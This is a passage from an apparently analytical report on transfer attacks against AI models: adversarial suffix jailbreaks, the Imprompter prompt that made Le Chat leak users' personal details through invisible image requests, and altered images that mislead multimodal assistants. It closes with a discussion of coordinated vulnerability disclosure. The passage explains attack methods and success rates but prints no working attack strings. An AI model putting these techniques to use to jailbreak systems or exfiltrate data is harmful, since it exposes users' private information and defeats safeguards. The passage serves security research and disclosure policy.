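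Zou and colleagues proposed a direct test, distilling Claude, GPT-4 and other targets in the same way to see whether success rose. In the one result of this kind they reported, suffixes built on models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success against a group of black-box models. If distillation is what matters, those suffixes should have had a larger advantage on Claude than on the other targets, and an average over the group can't show whether they did.

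Ball and colleagues found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen 2.5, which was easier to jailbreak, than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama. If transfer depended only on how similar two models were, it would work equally well in both directions. Demontis and colleagues' formula for image attacks allows for a difference, because swapping the surrogate and target leaves the cosine between their gradients unchanged but can change the size of the target's gradient. For language models too, transfer seems to depend on the target's own weakness as well as its resemblance to the surrogate. GPT-3.5 may have scored highest partly because it resembled Vicuna and partly because it was easy to jailbreak, but the 2023 results can't separate the two effects.

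The wording of the suffixes may also have helped them transfer. Zou and colleagues noticed that some contained fragments that made sense to a person and roughly matched the attack's purpose. An instruction that makes sense in English should have some effect on any model that can follow English instructions, whatever data its developers trained it on. The noise added to an adversarial photograph usually means nothing to a person.

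### What the vendors heard in 2023

Before publication, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The paper doesn't date the disclosure or mention any reply. Two of the six researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and Google's systems were among those tested.

The researchers left the complete suffixes and the most dangerous parts of the models' answers out of the paper, but released the code for the search. They argued that any determined team would have found the method, which was simple and close to earlier work, and that handwritten jailbreaks were already widely available. The second argument was reasonable in 2023, when the main danger was text that a user could get in other ways. The researchers also expected the risk to grow as people used language models in systems that act on their own.

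Withholding the suffixes mostly protected against people who would have copied and pasted them, because anyone with the skill and hardware to run the code could make new ones. The vendors could check whether a future version of their model resisted both the general method and the examples they had received.

### How Le Chat leaked personal details

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) instead used the search to attack an innocent user. They targeted assistants with tools, such as a web browser or a way to display images. To use a tool, the language model writes a command in a fixed format, and the software around it runs the command without showing it to the user.

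In the researchers' scenario, a job applicant wants help with a cover letter and finds a prompt on a prompt-sharing website. The prompt looks like gibberish, but such prompts are sometimes useful, so the applicant pastes it into Le Chat. The model picks out the applicant's personal details and writes a command to display an image from the attacker's server, with the details in the image's web address. Le Chat fetches the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker. The image is invisible, so the applicant sees an empty reply and assumes the prompt didn't work.

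This attack was harder to build than a jailbreak in one respect, because the model has to write a command with no formatting errors and with contents that change with each conversation. A jailbroken model usually carries on by itself once it has begun to comply.

The surrogate was also unusually close to the target, because Mistral had published the parameters of Mistral Nemo and the researchers attacked the version of Le Chat that ran on that model. They took their test conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and assistants, and chose ones about jobs, visas and other applications. They replaced redacted personal details with invented ones. They built the attack on 24 conversations and tested it on 25 others. For comparison, they tried a plain English instruction with the same purpose.

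| Measure | Attack on Mistral Nemo | Attack on Le Chat | Plain English on Le Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a working command | 100% | 100% | 44.0% |
| Share of leaked items that were personal details | 79.8% | 70.4% | 80.2% |
| Share of the personal details that leaked | 47.0% | 41.2% | 48.2% |

The last two rows cover only replies with a working command. The test conversations averaged 7.4 personal details each, so the attack leaked about three per conversation. The plain instruction leaked slightly more when it worked, but it worked less than half the time, so it averaged about 1.6 per conversation.

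The paper's abstract gives a success rate of nearly 80% for Le Chat, but that matches the 79.8% measured on the surrogate, and the figure for the product was 70.4%. Both figures probably understate accuracy, because the attack was also meant to collect the subject of the conversation, which the scoring counted as a mistake. The 100% success rate on Le Chat is uncertain because it comes from only 25 attempts, as Le Chat limited daily use and the researchers tried each conversation once. That result is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%.

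The same team tested ChatGLM, a Chinese assistant, using a small open model from the same family as the surrogate. One text produced a working command in 96% of conversations but leaked no personal details at all. Another leaked 63.0% of the details when its command worked, compared with 16.8% on the surrogate. Fu and colleagues suspect that ChatGLM ran a larger and substantially different model. Even within one vendor's family of models, then, results on the surrogate could be much too high or much too low. (The team also built attacks into images, but tested those only on a small open model that they ran themselves.)

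The experiment shows what happens after a user pastes the text into the assistant, but not how many people would paste gibberish from a stranger. The researchers suggest that an attacker could also hide the text in a web page or email that the assistant reads for the user. That would make the attack more serious, because the user would never have to see the text. In the tests on Le Chat and ChatGLM, however, the researchers entered the text directly.

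### From report to repair

Fu and colleagues give these dates, all in 2024:

- 9 September: they contact Mistral.
- 13 September: Mistral stops Le Chat from displaying external images.
- 18 September: they contact the ChatGLM team.
- 19 October: they publish the paper. The ChatGLM team has just told them that it has begun work on the problem.

Mistral answered promptly and rated the flaw as medium severity. The researchers don't say in their statement which scale the company used. CVSS, the scale used in the Proofpoint case, would give an easy attack over the internet that requires some action by the victim a score of 4.3 if the loss of confidentiality were low and 6.5 if it were high. Both scores count as Medium, so the rating seems reasonable.

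The researchers confirmed that the fix worked and cited an entry in Mistral's public changelog. In a post on his software blog, *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, Willison (2024) also describes the problem as patched. He adds that every chat interface should restrict images in this way.

Fu and colleagues had to try several times, through different channels, before the ChatGLM team replied. They published 31 days after first contacting the team, apparently before it had a fix. Their paper prints the attack texts in full, including those for ChatGLM, and they also put code and video demonstrations online. Mistral's users had by then been protected for more than a month, but ChatGLM's users may still have been exposed. Zou and colleagues had printed only fragments of their suffixes, even though most jailbreaks harm users less directly than a leak of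 personal data does. Fu and colleagues could have published the Mistral results in full and withheld the ChatGLM texts until that team had finished its fix.

### Fixing the product or the model

Mistral's fix stopped Le Chat from fetching the image but did not change the language model. The same text might still make the model collect a user's details and write the command, but without the image request, the details would stay in the conversation.

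Blocking external images was a better choice than training the model to ignore the researchers' text, because it stopped both versions of the attack and any future text that relied on external images. With the training alone, an attacker could have kept stealing details by using the plain English instruction, which required no search and had produced a working command in 44% of conversations.

A product that blocks images could still leak data if it lets its model open any web address. On their own copy of ChatGLM's open model, Fu and colleagues built another attack that used a web-browsing tool instead of an image, and it produced a working command 92.4% of the time. Vendors can limit which addresses the model can open or remove tools, but the researchers warn that this makes assistants less useful. They also doubt that vendors can rely on filters that reject strange-looking text, because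 some harmless prompts look strange and an attack can be written in more ordinary language.

Calling one of the 2023 jailbreaks "fixed" means only that a known example has been blocked. Zou and colleagues expected the examples in their paper to stop working once vendors knew about them, but were unsure whether anyone could solve the underlying problem. They say on their project page that vendors can often patch handwritten jailbreaks easily. Blocking one of their suffixes would probably be easy too, but an attacker could run the search again and get another.

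Mistral closed off an attack route by removing external images from Le Chat, which remained useful without them. Vendors can't solve this problem the same way, because the harmful content is in the assistant's reply, and an assistant has to reply to be useful. They can make a different change to the product and have a second model check each reply before the user sees it, but this protects users only when the second model judges the reply correctly.

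The other option is to change the model. Zou and colleagues were cautious about adversarial training, which developers of image systems rarely use, partly because it protects mainly against a narrow range of attacks. In their tests, however, the same four texts worked on 47.9% of requests to Claude 1 and 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. Some of that difference may be because Claude 2 was less similar to the surrogates, but the result shows that a newer commercial model could be far less vulnerable to the same attack.

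Fixes to a model are also harder to check. Fu and colleagues could confirm Mistral's fix by seeing whether Le Chat still fetched the image, but a vendor that has retrained its model can only estimate how often attacks still succeed. If it tries 100 harmful requests and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, and that estimate covers only the suffixes tested. An attacker can search for new suffixes on a surrogate the vendor has never considered.

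## Altered images shown to commercial multimodal models, 2023 to 2026

Chat assistants that accept pictures run on *multimodal* models, which can describe a photograph or answer questions about it. An attacker can alter a picture of a butterfly so that people still see a butterfly but the assistant describes someone lying in bed with cats. Researchers have tried such pictures on assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other vendors. The best attacks now succeed on most pictures, but the success rate depends heavily on how closely the assistant's description must match the one the attacker wanted.

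### Aiming at an embedding

A multimodal model usually has an *image encoder*, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers called *embeddings*, and a language model that writes a reply based on them. Vendors keep their encoders secret, so attackers use public ones as surrogates. The most common is CLIP, a family of free models. Each pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. As a result, pictures of similar things also tend to have similar embeddings.

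Embeddings remove a difficulty that Liu and colleagues had with Clarifai, whose labels differed from those of their surrogates. The attacker needs no labels, only an example of what the assistant should describe. Researchers usually call this example the target image, but *goal image* avoids confusion with the target, the product under attack. If x is the original picture, g the goal image, δ the alteration and f the surrogate's image encoder, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises

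cos(f(x + δ), f(g)), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

Here the cosine compares two embeddings instead of two gradients. The attacker raises the cosine in small steps, usually 300, and trims any change that exceeds ε, which is again usually 16/255.

The attack transfers if an alteration that moves CLIP's embedding of the butterfly towards the cats also moves the secret encoder's embedding that way. This is plausible if both encoders learned similar features from similar pictures. But in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) compared ten image encoders on the same picture and found that the encoders concentrated on quite different parts of it.

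### Crops, ensembles and layers

Matching the whole altered picture to a whole target image rarely works on commercial products. AttackVLM, an early attack that does this with a single surrogate model, succeeded on only 2% to 4% of pictures when Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried it on GPT-5. M-Attack, published in 2025, succeeded on 96%. It uses an ensemble of CLIP encoders and, at every step, matches a random crop of the altered picture with a random crop of the target image. The alteration therefore has to suggest the target in many parts of the picture and can't depend on one exact position.

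Random crops also make the search erratic. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that M-Attack's gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity close to 0, even when the crops overlapped heavily. (Most of this team had also worked on M-Attack.) CLIP's encoders cut a picture into a fixed grid of squares, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every square.

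Their improved attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of K crops at each step. The team treats each gradient as a part common to all crops plus a part peculiar to one crop. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ the average correlation between the peculiar parts, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ρσ²(K − 1)/K

If ρ is 0.05, ten crops reduce the limit to 14.5% of σ², but no number of crops can bring it below 5%. M-Attack-V2 uses ten crops, and the cosine similarity between its gradients at successive steps is about 0.2. It also crops the target image less heavily, because a different crop changes what the attack is aiming at. Instead, it adds two similar images as extra targets.

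The choice of encoders for the ensemble can determine which vendor's product looks vulnerable. In tests on older models, Zhao and colleagues built one set of images using two CLIP encoders that divide images into 32-pixel squares. That set succeeded on 79% of attempts against GPT-4o and 70% against Claude 3.7. Images built using two encoders with 14-pixel squares succeeded on 94% of attempts against GPT-4o but only 6% against Claude 3.7. M-Attack-V2 therefore mixes encoders with squares of 14, 16 and 32 pixels.

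O-Attack, from September 2026, also changes which part of the surrogate the attack uses. An encoder processes a picture in a series of layers, and earlier attacks matched only the output of the last one. Nie, Zhang and colleagues found in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) that several late layers also capture what a picture means. Some of these layers resembled those of an open multimodal model more closely than the last layer did. Two layers resemble each other in this sense if they arrange the same 1,000 pictures similarly, with the same ones close together.

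O-Attack matches the last 15 layers of the largest CLIP encoder and the last four of two smaller ones. It also pulls the altered picture's embedding towards captions of the goal image and away from captions of the original. While it searches, it switches off random parts of the surrogates, so that the alteration can't rely on any one of them. Finally, it rewards agreement by maximising, in simplified form,

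average match − λ × variance of the matches

Suppose one alteration matches the goal with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three surrogates, and another scores 0.65 on all three. The first has a higher average, 0.70 to 0.65. With λ = 1, subtracting the variance of 0.08 lowers its total to 0.62, below the second's 0.65. An attacker who can't see the target's encoder has good reason to prefer the second, since the target may resemble the surrogate on which the first scored 0.3.

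In tests on six commercial models, the complete attack succeeded on an average of 81.4% of pictures. Its success rate fell to 71.2% without the random switching and to 64.2% without the captions. The attack took about four minutes per picture on one consumer graphics card.

### From Bard to GPT-6

In 2023 Attack-Bard, a study by Dong and colleagues, tested altered images on Bard, then Google's chat assistant. Zhao and colleagues say the study's method looked for alterations that would still work if conditions changed slightly, and varied the image's fine and coarse patterns during the search. The stronger version of the method does poorly on recent models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured success rates of 4% to 7% on three models, and Zhao and colleagues measured 11% on GPT-6 Astra and 17% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. These retests don't show how vulnerable Bard was, because Google has since replaced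 the models behind it and the later teams used their own success criteria.

M-Attack's title claims a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Its success rate was much lower when Nie and colleagues compared it with O-Attack on newer models. Both attacks used the same three surrogates and a budget of 16/255.

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
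| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Average of ten models | 36.2% | 65.5% | 77.1% |

O-Attack had the highest success rate of the seven attacks on all ten models. Some of these models, which the team calls "frontier commercial", are light versions that vendors sell for speed and low cost, including the Gemini model. At least four of the ten have published parameters, so an attacker wouldn't need a surrogate for them. The average of 77.1% therefore doesn't measure how well vendors' strongest unpublished models resist. Among 14 other widely used models, the rate ranged from 49.2% on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite to 95.5% on LLaVA, an open research model.

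O-Attack's average success rate on six of the ten models fell from 81.4% at a budget of 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. GPT-5.4 still failed on 52% of pictures at 8/255, while Kimi K2.5's failure rate fell from 79.7% at 16/255 to 25% at 8/255. The rates at the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages, unlike those at 16/255, which suggests that the team tested them on about 100 pictures instead of the 1,000 in the main test. The overall decline is too large to be due to chance, but the differences between models are less certain.

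At 16/255 the alteration can also contain recognizable traces of the goal image. Nie and colleagues saw coherent outlines from it when they amplified O-Attack's alterations. Some models described the altered picture as surreal, composite or distorted, apparently because they detected two scenes in it. So a model that mentions the goal may be detecting a faint image that is really there. It still makes a serious mistake if it reports that image as the main subject and ignores what a person would see.

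### How close is close enough?

A description can be partly right, whereas a classifier either returns the chosen label or doesn't. Researchers usually have the target model describe both the altered picture and the goal image. Another AI model, the *judge*, then scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success. They instruct the judge to give 0.5 to 0.7 when the descriptions share a subject but details are missing or the perspective differs, and 0.3 to 0.5 when they share only a general theme.

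The instructions also say that extra information should not lower the score much unless it contradicts the other description, so a description that mixes the original and goal images could still count as a success. In one example, the team altered a picture of a motorboat to look like sheep in a field. Gemini reported sheep inside a red Yamaha vehicle, and Claude reported sheep in a truck with a Yamaha boat on top. The sheep came from the goal image and the Yamaha from the original.

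M-Attack, M-Attack-V2 and VISTA, the attack that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy introduced in October 2026, all use a threshold of 0.3. The pair also report what happens to VISTA's success rates when the threshold rises:

| Target | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

Raising the threshold for counting a success would make the attack on Claude fail most of the time instead of succeeding most of the time, even with the same pictures and replies. O-Attack's success rates also fall as the threshold rises, and on many models they approach zero at the strictest settings. Over most of the range, however, O-Attack still has a higher success rate than FOA-Attack, the rival in Nie and colleagues' comparison. A ranking of attacks can thus be more reliable than the individual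 success rates.

Three people checked 300 of VISTA's results without seeing the judge's decisions. By majority vote they counted 77.7% as successes, compared with the judge's 79.3%, and they agreed with the judge on 93.7% of individual cases. This is good evidence that the judge works well at a threshold of 0.3. It also suggests the people were fairly lenient, since they probably accepted many descriptions that a threshold of 0.5 would reject. Chance matches are unlikely to explain the results, because AttackVLM scored 4% or less on all three commercial models under the same rule.

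Counting keywords gives a better idea of how much of the goal scene comes through. Each goal image had three keywords. GPT-5's descriptions of VISTA's pictures contained or implied at least one keyword 91% of the time, but all three only 22% of the time. The older M-Attack conveyed more detail by this measure. Its pictures produced at least two keywords 63% of the time, compared with 39% for VISTA, although the two attacks had almost identical success rates on GPT-5 (96% for M-Attack and 97% for VISTA).

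An attacker may also be satisfied with any wrong answer. Nie and colleagues asked six models questions with known answers about unaltered pictures, and the models scored 60.7% on average. The average fell to 29.3% on pictures altered by M-Attack and 16.1% on those altered by O-Attack. On almost the same six models, M-Attack had produced the intended description only 39.7% of the time. Many of its apparent failures may therefore have been untargeted successes that kept the model from interpreting the original picture correctly. The team also found that altered pictures of unsafe content often got past models asked to moderate images.

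### Newer models or a stricter rule

M-Attack's drop from a success rate of over 90% in 2025 to 29.1% on GPT-5.4 may overstate OpenAI's progress, because the higher figure uses a threshold of 0.3 and the lower one a threshold of 0.5. In VISTA's results, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 removed about 29% of successes on GPT-5 and 56% of those on Claude. If M-Attack lost a similar share on GPT-5.4, its success rate at the 0.3 threshold would be roughly 41% to 66%. The stricter threshold would then explain part of the drop, but the newer model would still be harder to mislead.

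Zhao and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they kept the threshold at 0.3 for old and new models. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99% of pictures against GPT-4o and 60% against GPT-6 Astra. Against Anthropic's models, its success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The team switched the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol between the old and new tests. But a stricter or more lenient judge would tend to move both vendors' figures in the same direction, so at least one of the changes probably reflects the models.

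The paper also reports different success rates in different places for what appear to be the same settings. For M-Attack-V2, it gives 58%, 72% and 76% on GPT-6 Luna, and 60%, 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra. Each rate comes from about 100 pictures, and the models don't always give the same answer twice, so small differences between attacks or vendors in such tests mean little.

Results differ more for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that M-Attack succeeded on 9% of pictures, while Nie and colleagues report 42.8%. The success threshold can't explain the gap, because the lower figure comes from the looser threshold. The teams may have used different picture sizes, pictures, surrogates or ways of querying the model. Attack success on Claude 3.7 had depended heavily on the choice of CLIP encoders, so a small difference in the surrogate ensemble might explain the gap, but neither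 paper establishes the cause.

A product's name doesn't identify what researchers tested. Nie and colleagues report their main results for Grok 4.3, but their list of exact model versions contains Grok 4.1 Fast. They reached the commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many vendors, and they warn that vendors' updates can change the replies. To tell whether a vendor has improved, a tester would have to send the same altered pictures to each new version, with the same questions, judge and threshold. A fall in the success rate would still not prove that the new version is safer, because an attack built for the old version may be out of date. For example, M-Attack succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and the attack's successor 60%, so a test using only M-Attack would have made the model look much safer.

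### With and without help from the target

O-Attack sends nothing to the target until the picture is finished. VISTA comes in two versions, and comparing them shows how much a limited number of queries would add. Both versions first cover small parts of the original picture with a grey square. They then ask a multimodal model to describe each copy of the picture and to answer two further questions that test how readily it will report the goal. If covering one part changes the answers a lot, the attack concentrates its alteration there.

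VISTA-Proxy sends these questions to Qwen3-VL, an open model that the attacker runs locally, so it needs no queries to the target. VISTA-Victim sends them to the target. It asks three questions for each of 40 positions of the grey square and requests one description of the uncovered picture, which makes 3 × 40 + 1 = 121 queries per picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy put the cost at 15 to 21 cents. In both versions, the gradients come only from a set of public image encoders.

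| Target | No queries to target | 121 queries to target | 95% interval with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% | 91.5% to 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 85% | 76.7% to 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% | 60.4% to 78.1% |

The queries seem to raise the success rate by four to six points, but each rate comes from 100 pictures, so the gain could be largely chance. Most of the benefit evidently comes from asking some multimodal model which parts matter, and a free one does nearly as well. On Claude, VISTA-Victim's success rate fell from 70% to 19% without this step. Queries alone don't make an attack strong. A version of AttackVLM that used about 800 queries per picture never exceeded a 3% success rate.

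VISTA-Victim sends the vendor dozens of nearly identical pictures with a grey square in different places, a pattern that a monitoring system could notice. VISTA-Proxy sends only the finished picture.

"No queries" describes only how each picture is made, however. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose one of VISTA's settings by comparing seven options on the same three commercial models they used for the final results. Their default signal weights also had the best average of the four sets they tried on those models. An attacker without this feedback might choose worse settings. With equal weights, for instance, success fell from 93% to 86% on GPT-5, although it rose from 64% to 68% on Claude.

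The pair also uploaded 100 of VISTA-Proxy's pictures by hand to the vendors' ordinary websites, where unknown processing might have made them ineffective. They report an overall success rate of 92%, higher than the 79.3% average through the APIs. This is surprising if the websites add obstacles, but the paper describes the pictures as selected, so they may have been better than average. The test does show that such pictures can still work when uploaded to a real product.

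### Reasoning, smoothing and the vendors

Many recent models can reason through a problem before they answer. Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not consistently help the models resist the attack. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort. That increase may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that reasoning protects the model. In one case, the model described the picture correctly without reasoning and wrongly with it.

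Text reasoning begins after the image encoder has run, so if the encoder has represented an image of a butterfly as a bedroom with cats, the model reasons about cats. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, which can also reason with images, sometimes mentioned suspicious marks in the picture but still gave the description the attacker wanted. M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 98% of attempts against o3.

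A vendor could try to remove the alteration before the encoder sees the picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested several simple ways of doing this on 50 pictures, with GPT-5 as the target. VISTA succeeded on 94% of them without any defence. JPEG compression and resizing, which many products apply anyway, left the rate between 90% and 96%. Smoothing worked better:

- Adding random noise reduced it to 68%.
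- Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 64%.
- Replacing each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood reduced it to 56%.

These rates use the 0.3 threshold and may understate the benefit of smoothing. Averaging the pixels lowered the mean similarity score from 0.548 to 0.296, so many of the remaining successes were probably weak matches. But smoothing also blurs ordinary pictures, which could make an assistant less useful by leaving it unable to read small print. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could also include it in the search.

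Retraining the encoder would be a more thorough defence, as it was for image classifiers. GPT-6's greater resistance might come from such training or, equally, from an encoder that resembles CLIP less. Outsiders can't tell which from success rates alone.

None of the three recent papers describes any contact with vendors in its main text. Nie and colleagues' ethics statement says that the methods are for authorised testing, but it doesn't mention telling the vendors or say whether any of them had authorised the tests. Their paper links to a code repository. Zhao and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they release code and data to support research on defences and avoid configurations that would make real attacks easier, but their paper lists the surrogates and the main settings of the attack. One of O-Attack's pictures misled models from six vendors, so a warning to a single company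 would not have covered most of the affected products.

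## Reporting a flaw that several vendors share

Software security has a standard procedure for warning vendors about flaws, but it works best when a single vendor makes the flawed product and can patch it. An attack that transfers between AI models may have no complete fix, and it may affect companies the tester has never heard of. Since 2025, several groups have proposed ways to handle such flaws, but researchers still disagree about when and how much to publish.

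### The standard procedure

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, disclosure is a loop. The finder keeps asking what to do with the information and "who else should I tell?" until nothing remains to do and nobody remains to tell. With one vendor the loop is short:

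1. The researcher reports the flaw to the vendor in private, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The vendor checks the report and prepares a fix.
3. The two sides agree on a publication date.
4. The vendor releases the fix, and the researcher publishes the finding.

Without a deadline, a vendor could put off the last step forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish the customary limit of 90 days. CERT/CC allows less time. Under the timetable in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, it starts planning publication 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, unless it has negotiated another date with the reporter. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* applies the 45 days whether or not a patch exists, though CERT/CC may change the date if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the fix requires a change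 to an established standard.

If a vendor stops answering, some researchers tell it they plan to publish, then do so. Others ask CERT/CC to contact the vendor for them. CERT/CC checks the report first, and it can decline a valid one because the flaw is minor or CERT/CC lacks the time.

CERT/CC has already used this procedure for jailbreaks. According to its note on a flaw in ChatGPT, written by Christopher Cullen, OpenAI was notified on 16 December 2024. CERT/CC updated OpenAI's entry 45 days later, on 30 January 2025, and by then OpenAI had "mitigated" the flaw. In April 2025 CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a single note about jailbreaks that worked on a number of AI services. One notice can therefore cover a shared flaw if someone has worked out which services to include.

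### What changes when an attack transfers

The tester often can't tell which companies are affected. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who spot a problem in one model don't look across all the vendors for the same weakness. Trying the attack on every product would take time, money and permission. A failed attempt wouldn't prove that a product lacks the flaw either, because an attack built on a different surrogate might have succeeded. The models also run inside other companies' products, often without the public's knowledge (Longpre and Appel, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*), so nobody has a complete list of the companies to warn.

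Anyone who sets a deadline also assumes that the vendor can fix the flaw in time. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that machine-learning models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, so their flaws are often harder to identify precisely. Mistral stopped Le Chat's leak within four days by blocking external images. But a company whose image encoder mistakes a butterfly for a bedroom with cats might have to retrain the encoder, and attackers might still find pictures that fool the new one.

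Open-weight models add another problem because the developer can release a corrected version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Others may have trained those copies further and built products on them. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argues that companies' guidance on which reports they accept needs to take account of these altered copies. Under the European standard ETSI EN 304 223, developers should have contingency plans for models they can't easily update, according to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*. A period of secrecy gives the developer time to protect its own hosted service and prepare advice for everyone else, but it can't protect people who never install the new version.

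Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) considered how to adapt software practice in a joint 2025 project, AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Professional Security, a trade magazine, they proposed principles for company programmes that pay people who find ways around a model's safeguards, and for programmes that only take their reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies advised companies to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work. This advice is sensible for one company with one programme, but the agencies listed how companies should work together on attacks that transfer across models as a question for further research.

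### Transluce's 60 days

Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that evaluates AI systems, gave a partial answer a year later. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, treats a flaw as a *security vulnerability* if it is reproducible and meets three conditions:

- People widely agree that the flaw is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could soon use it to do concrete harm, and would gain meaningful help from it.
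- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Most such flaws are conventional, like leaks of private data. Transluce also includes a few severe safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. It calls nearly everything else a *behavioral flaw*, including flattery, deception and harmful answers about mental health.

This division is clear in some of the earlier cases but not in others. Transluce evaluated none of them, so the last column is inferred from its definitions.

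| Case | Available fix | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint's exposed scores | Stop adding scores to email headers | Security vulnerability |
| Le Chat's leak of personal details | Block external images | Security vulnerability |
| Suffixes that jailbreak many models | Block known examples or retrain, with uncertain results | Security vulnerability, because it is a universal jailbreak |
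| Altered pictures that mislead chat assistants | Smooth the picture first, a partial fix | Unclear |

Universal jailbreaks fit the definition only if a feasible fix exists, and experts disagree about whether one does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also quote Google's contrary view that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Both views are partly right about the suffix attacks, where blocking the known examples doesn't stop new ones.

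The condition about a fix makes sense because secrecy protects users only if the vendor uses the time well. Otherwise it just keeps users uninformed. But advance notice can help even when a vendor can't fix its model, since the vendor might still add monitoring or warn its customers. Outside testers also can't easily judge what is feasible inside a system they can't inspect.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before publishing it. If the system is publicly available, Transluce usually waits no more than 60 days after that to publish. It allows longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. For behavioral flaws, it decides case by case whether to give any notice. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the vendor is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public or keep people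 from choosing a safer product.

If Transluce reasonably believes that a security vulnerability could transfer, it may also give the details to other developers and to the platforms that host their systems. It doesn't need proof that their products are vulnerable. This standard suits transfer attacks well, because getting proof would mean attacking every product. But Transluce doesn't commit to sharing the details. It also doesn't specify what happens when vendors receive reports at different times. If one company gets the report on day 0 and another on day 45, a shared deadline of day 60 leaves the second company 15 days. A tester can avoid this by preparing all the reports first and sending them together.

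Transluce may decline to give advance notice to companies that offer no legal protection for good-faith reporters or that have repeatedly retaliated against them. This protects the researcher but hurts the company's users, who had no say in how the company treats researchers. The harm may be worse when several vendors share the flaw, because the other vendors' fixes could show attackers what to try on the company that received no warning.

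### Keeping some attacks back

Transluce may also withhold some of its attack strings from the vendor to check the fix later. Suppose a tester has 100 working strings, sends the vendor 70 and keeps 30. After the fix, none of the 70 works, but 24 of the 30 withheld strings still do. The vendor has blocked the examples it received but left most of the flaw in place. If none of the 30 worked, that would be more encouraging, though the true success rate of similar strings could still be as high as about 10%.

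SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, uses the same principle. It keeps one set of its test tasks to itself and compares a model's performance on those tasks with its performance on the rest.

Retesting a hosted product can use up the withheld strings, because the tester has to send them to the vendor's servers, where the vendor can record them. Withholding strings also gives the vendor fewer examples to learn from. If several vendors share the flaw, the tester has to withhold the same strings from all of them, in case one passes them on. It is probably better to withhold strings made by the same method as those in the report, because a vendor could fix everything reported and still fail a retest that used a different method.

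Transluce wrote its policy to satisfy AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish a disclosure policy and follow it. Other parts of the standard cover access to the model, conflicts of interest and control over the findings. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, lets developers read its reports before publication and point out confidential business information, but doesn't let them remove unfavourable results.

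AEF-1 applies to organisations that adopt it, and many of their tests depend on special access from the developer. That access can come with a confidentiality agreement, which Transluce admits may keep it from following its own policy. An evaluator with privileged access may therefore find more flaws than someone who worked from a surrogate and an ordinary customer account, but be less free to warn other vendors.

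### One report for many recipients

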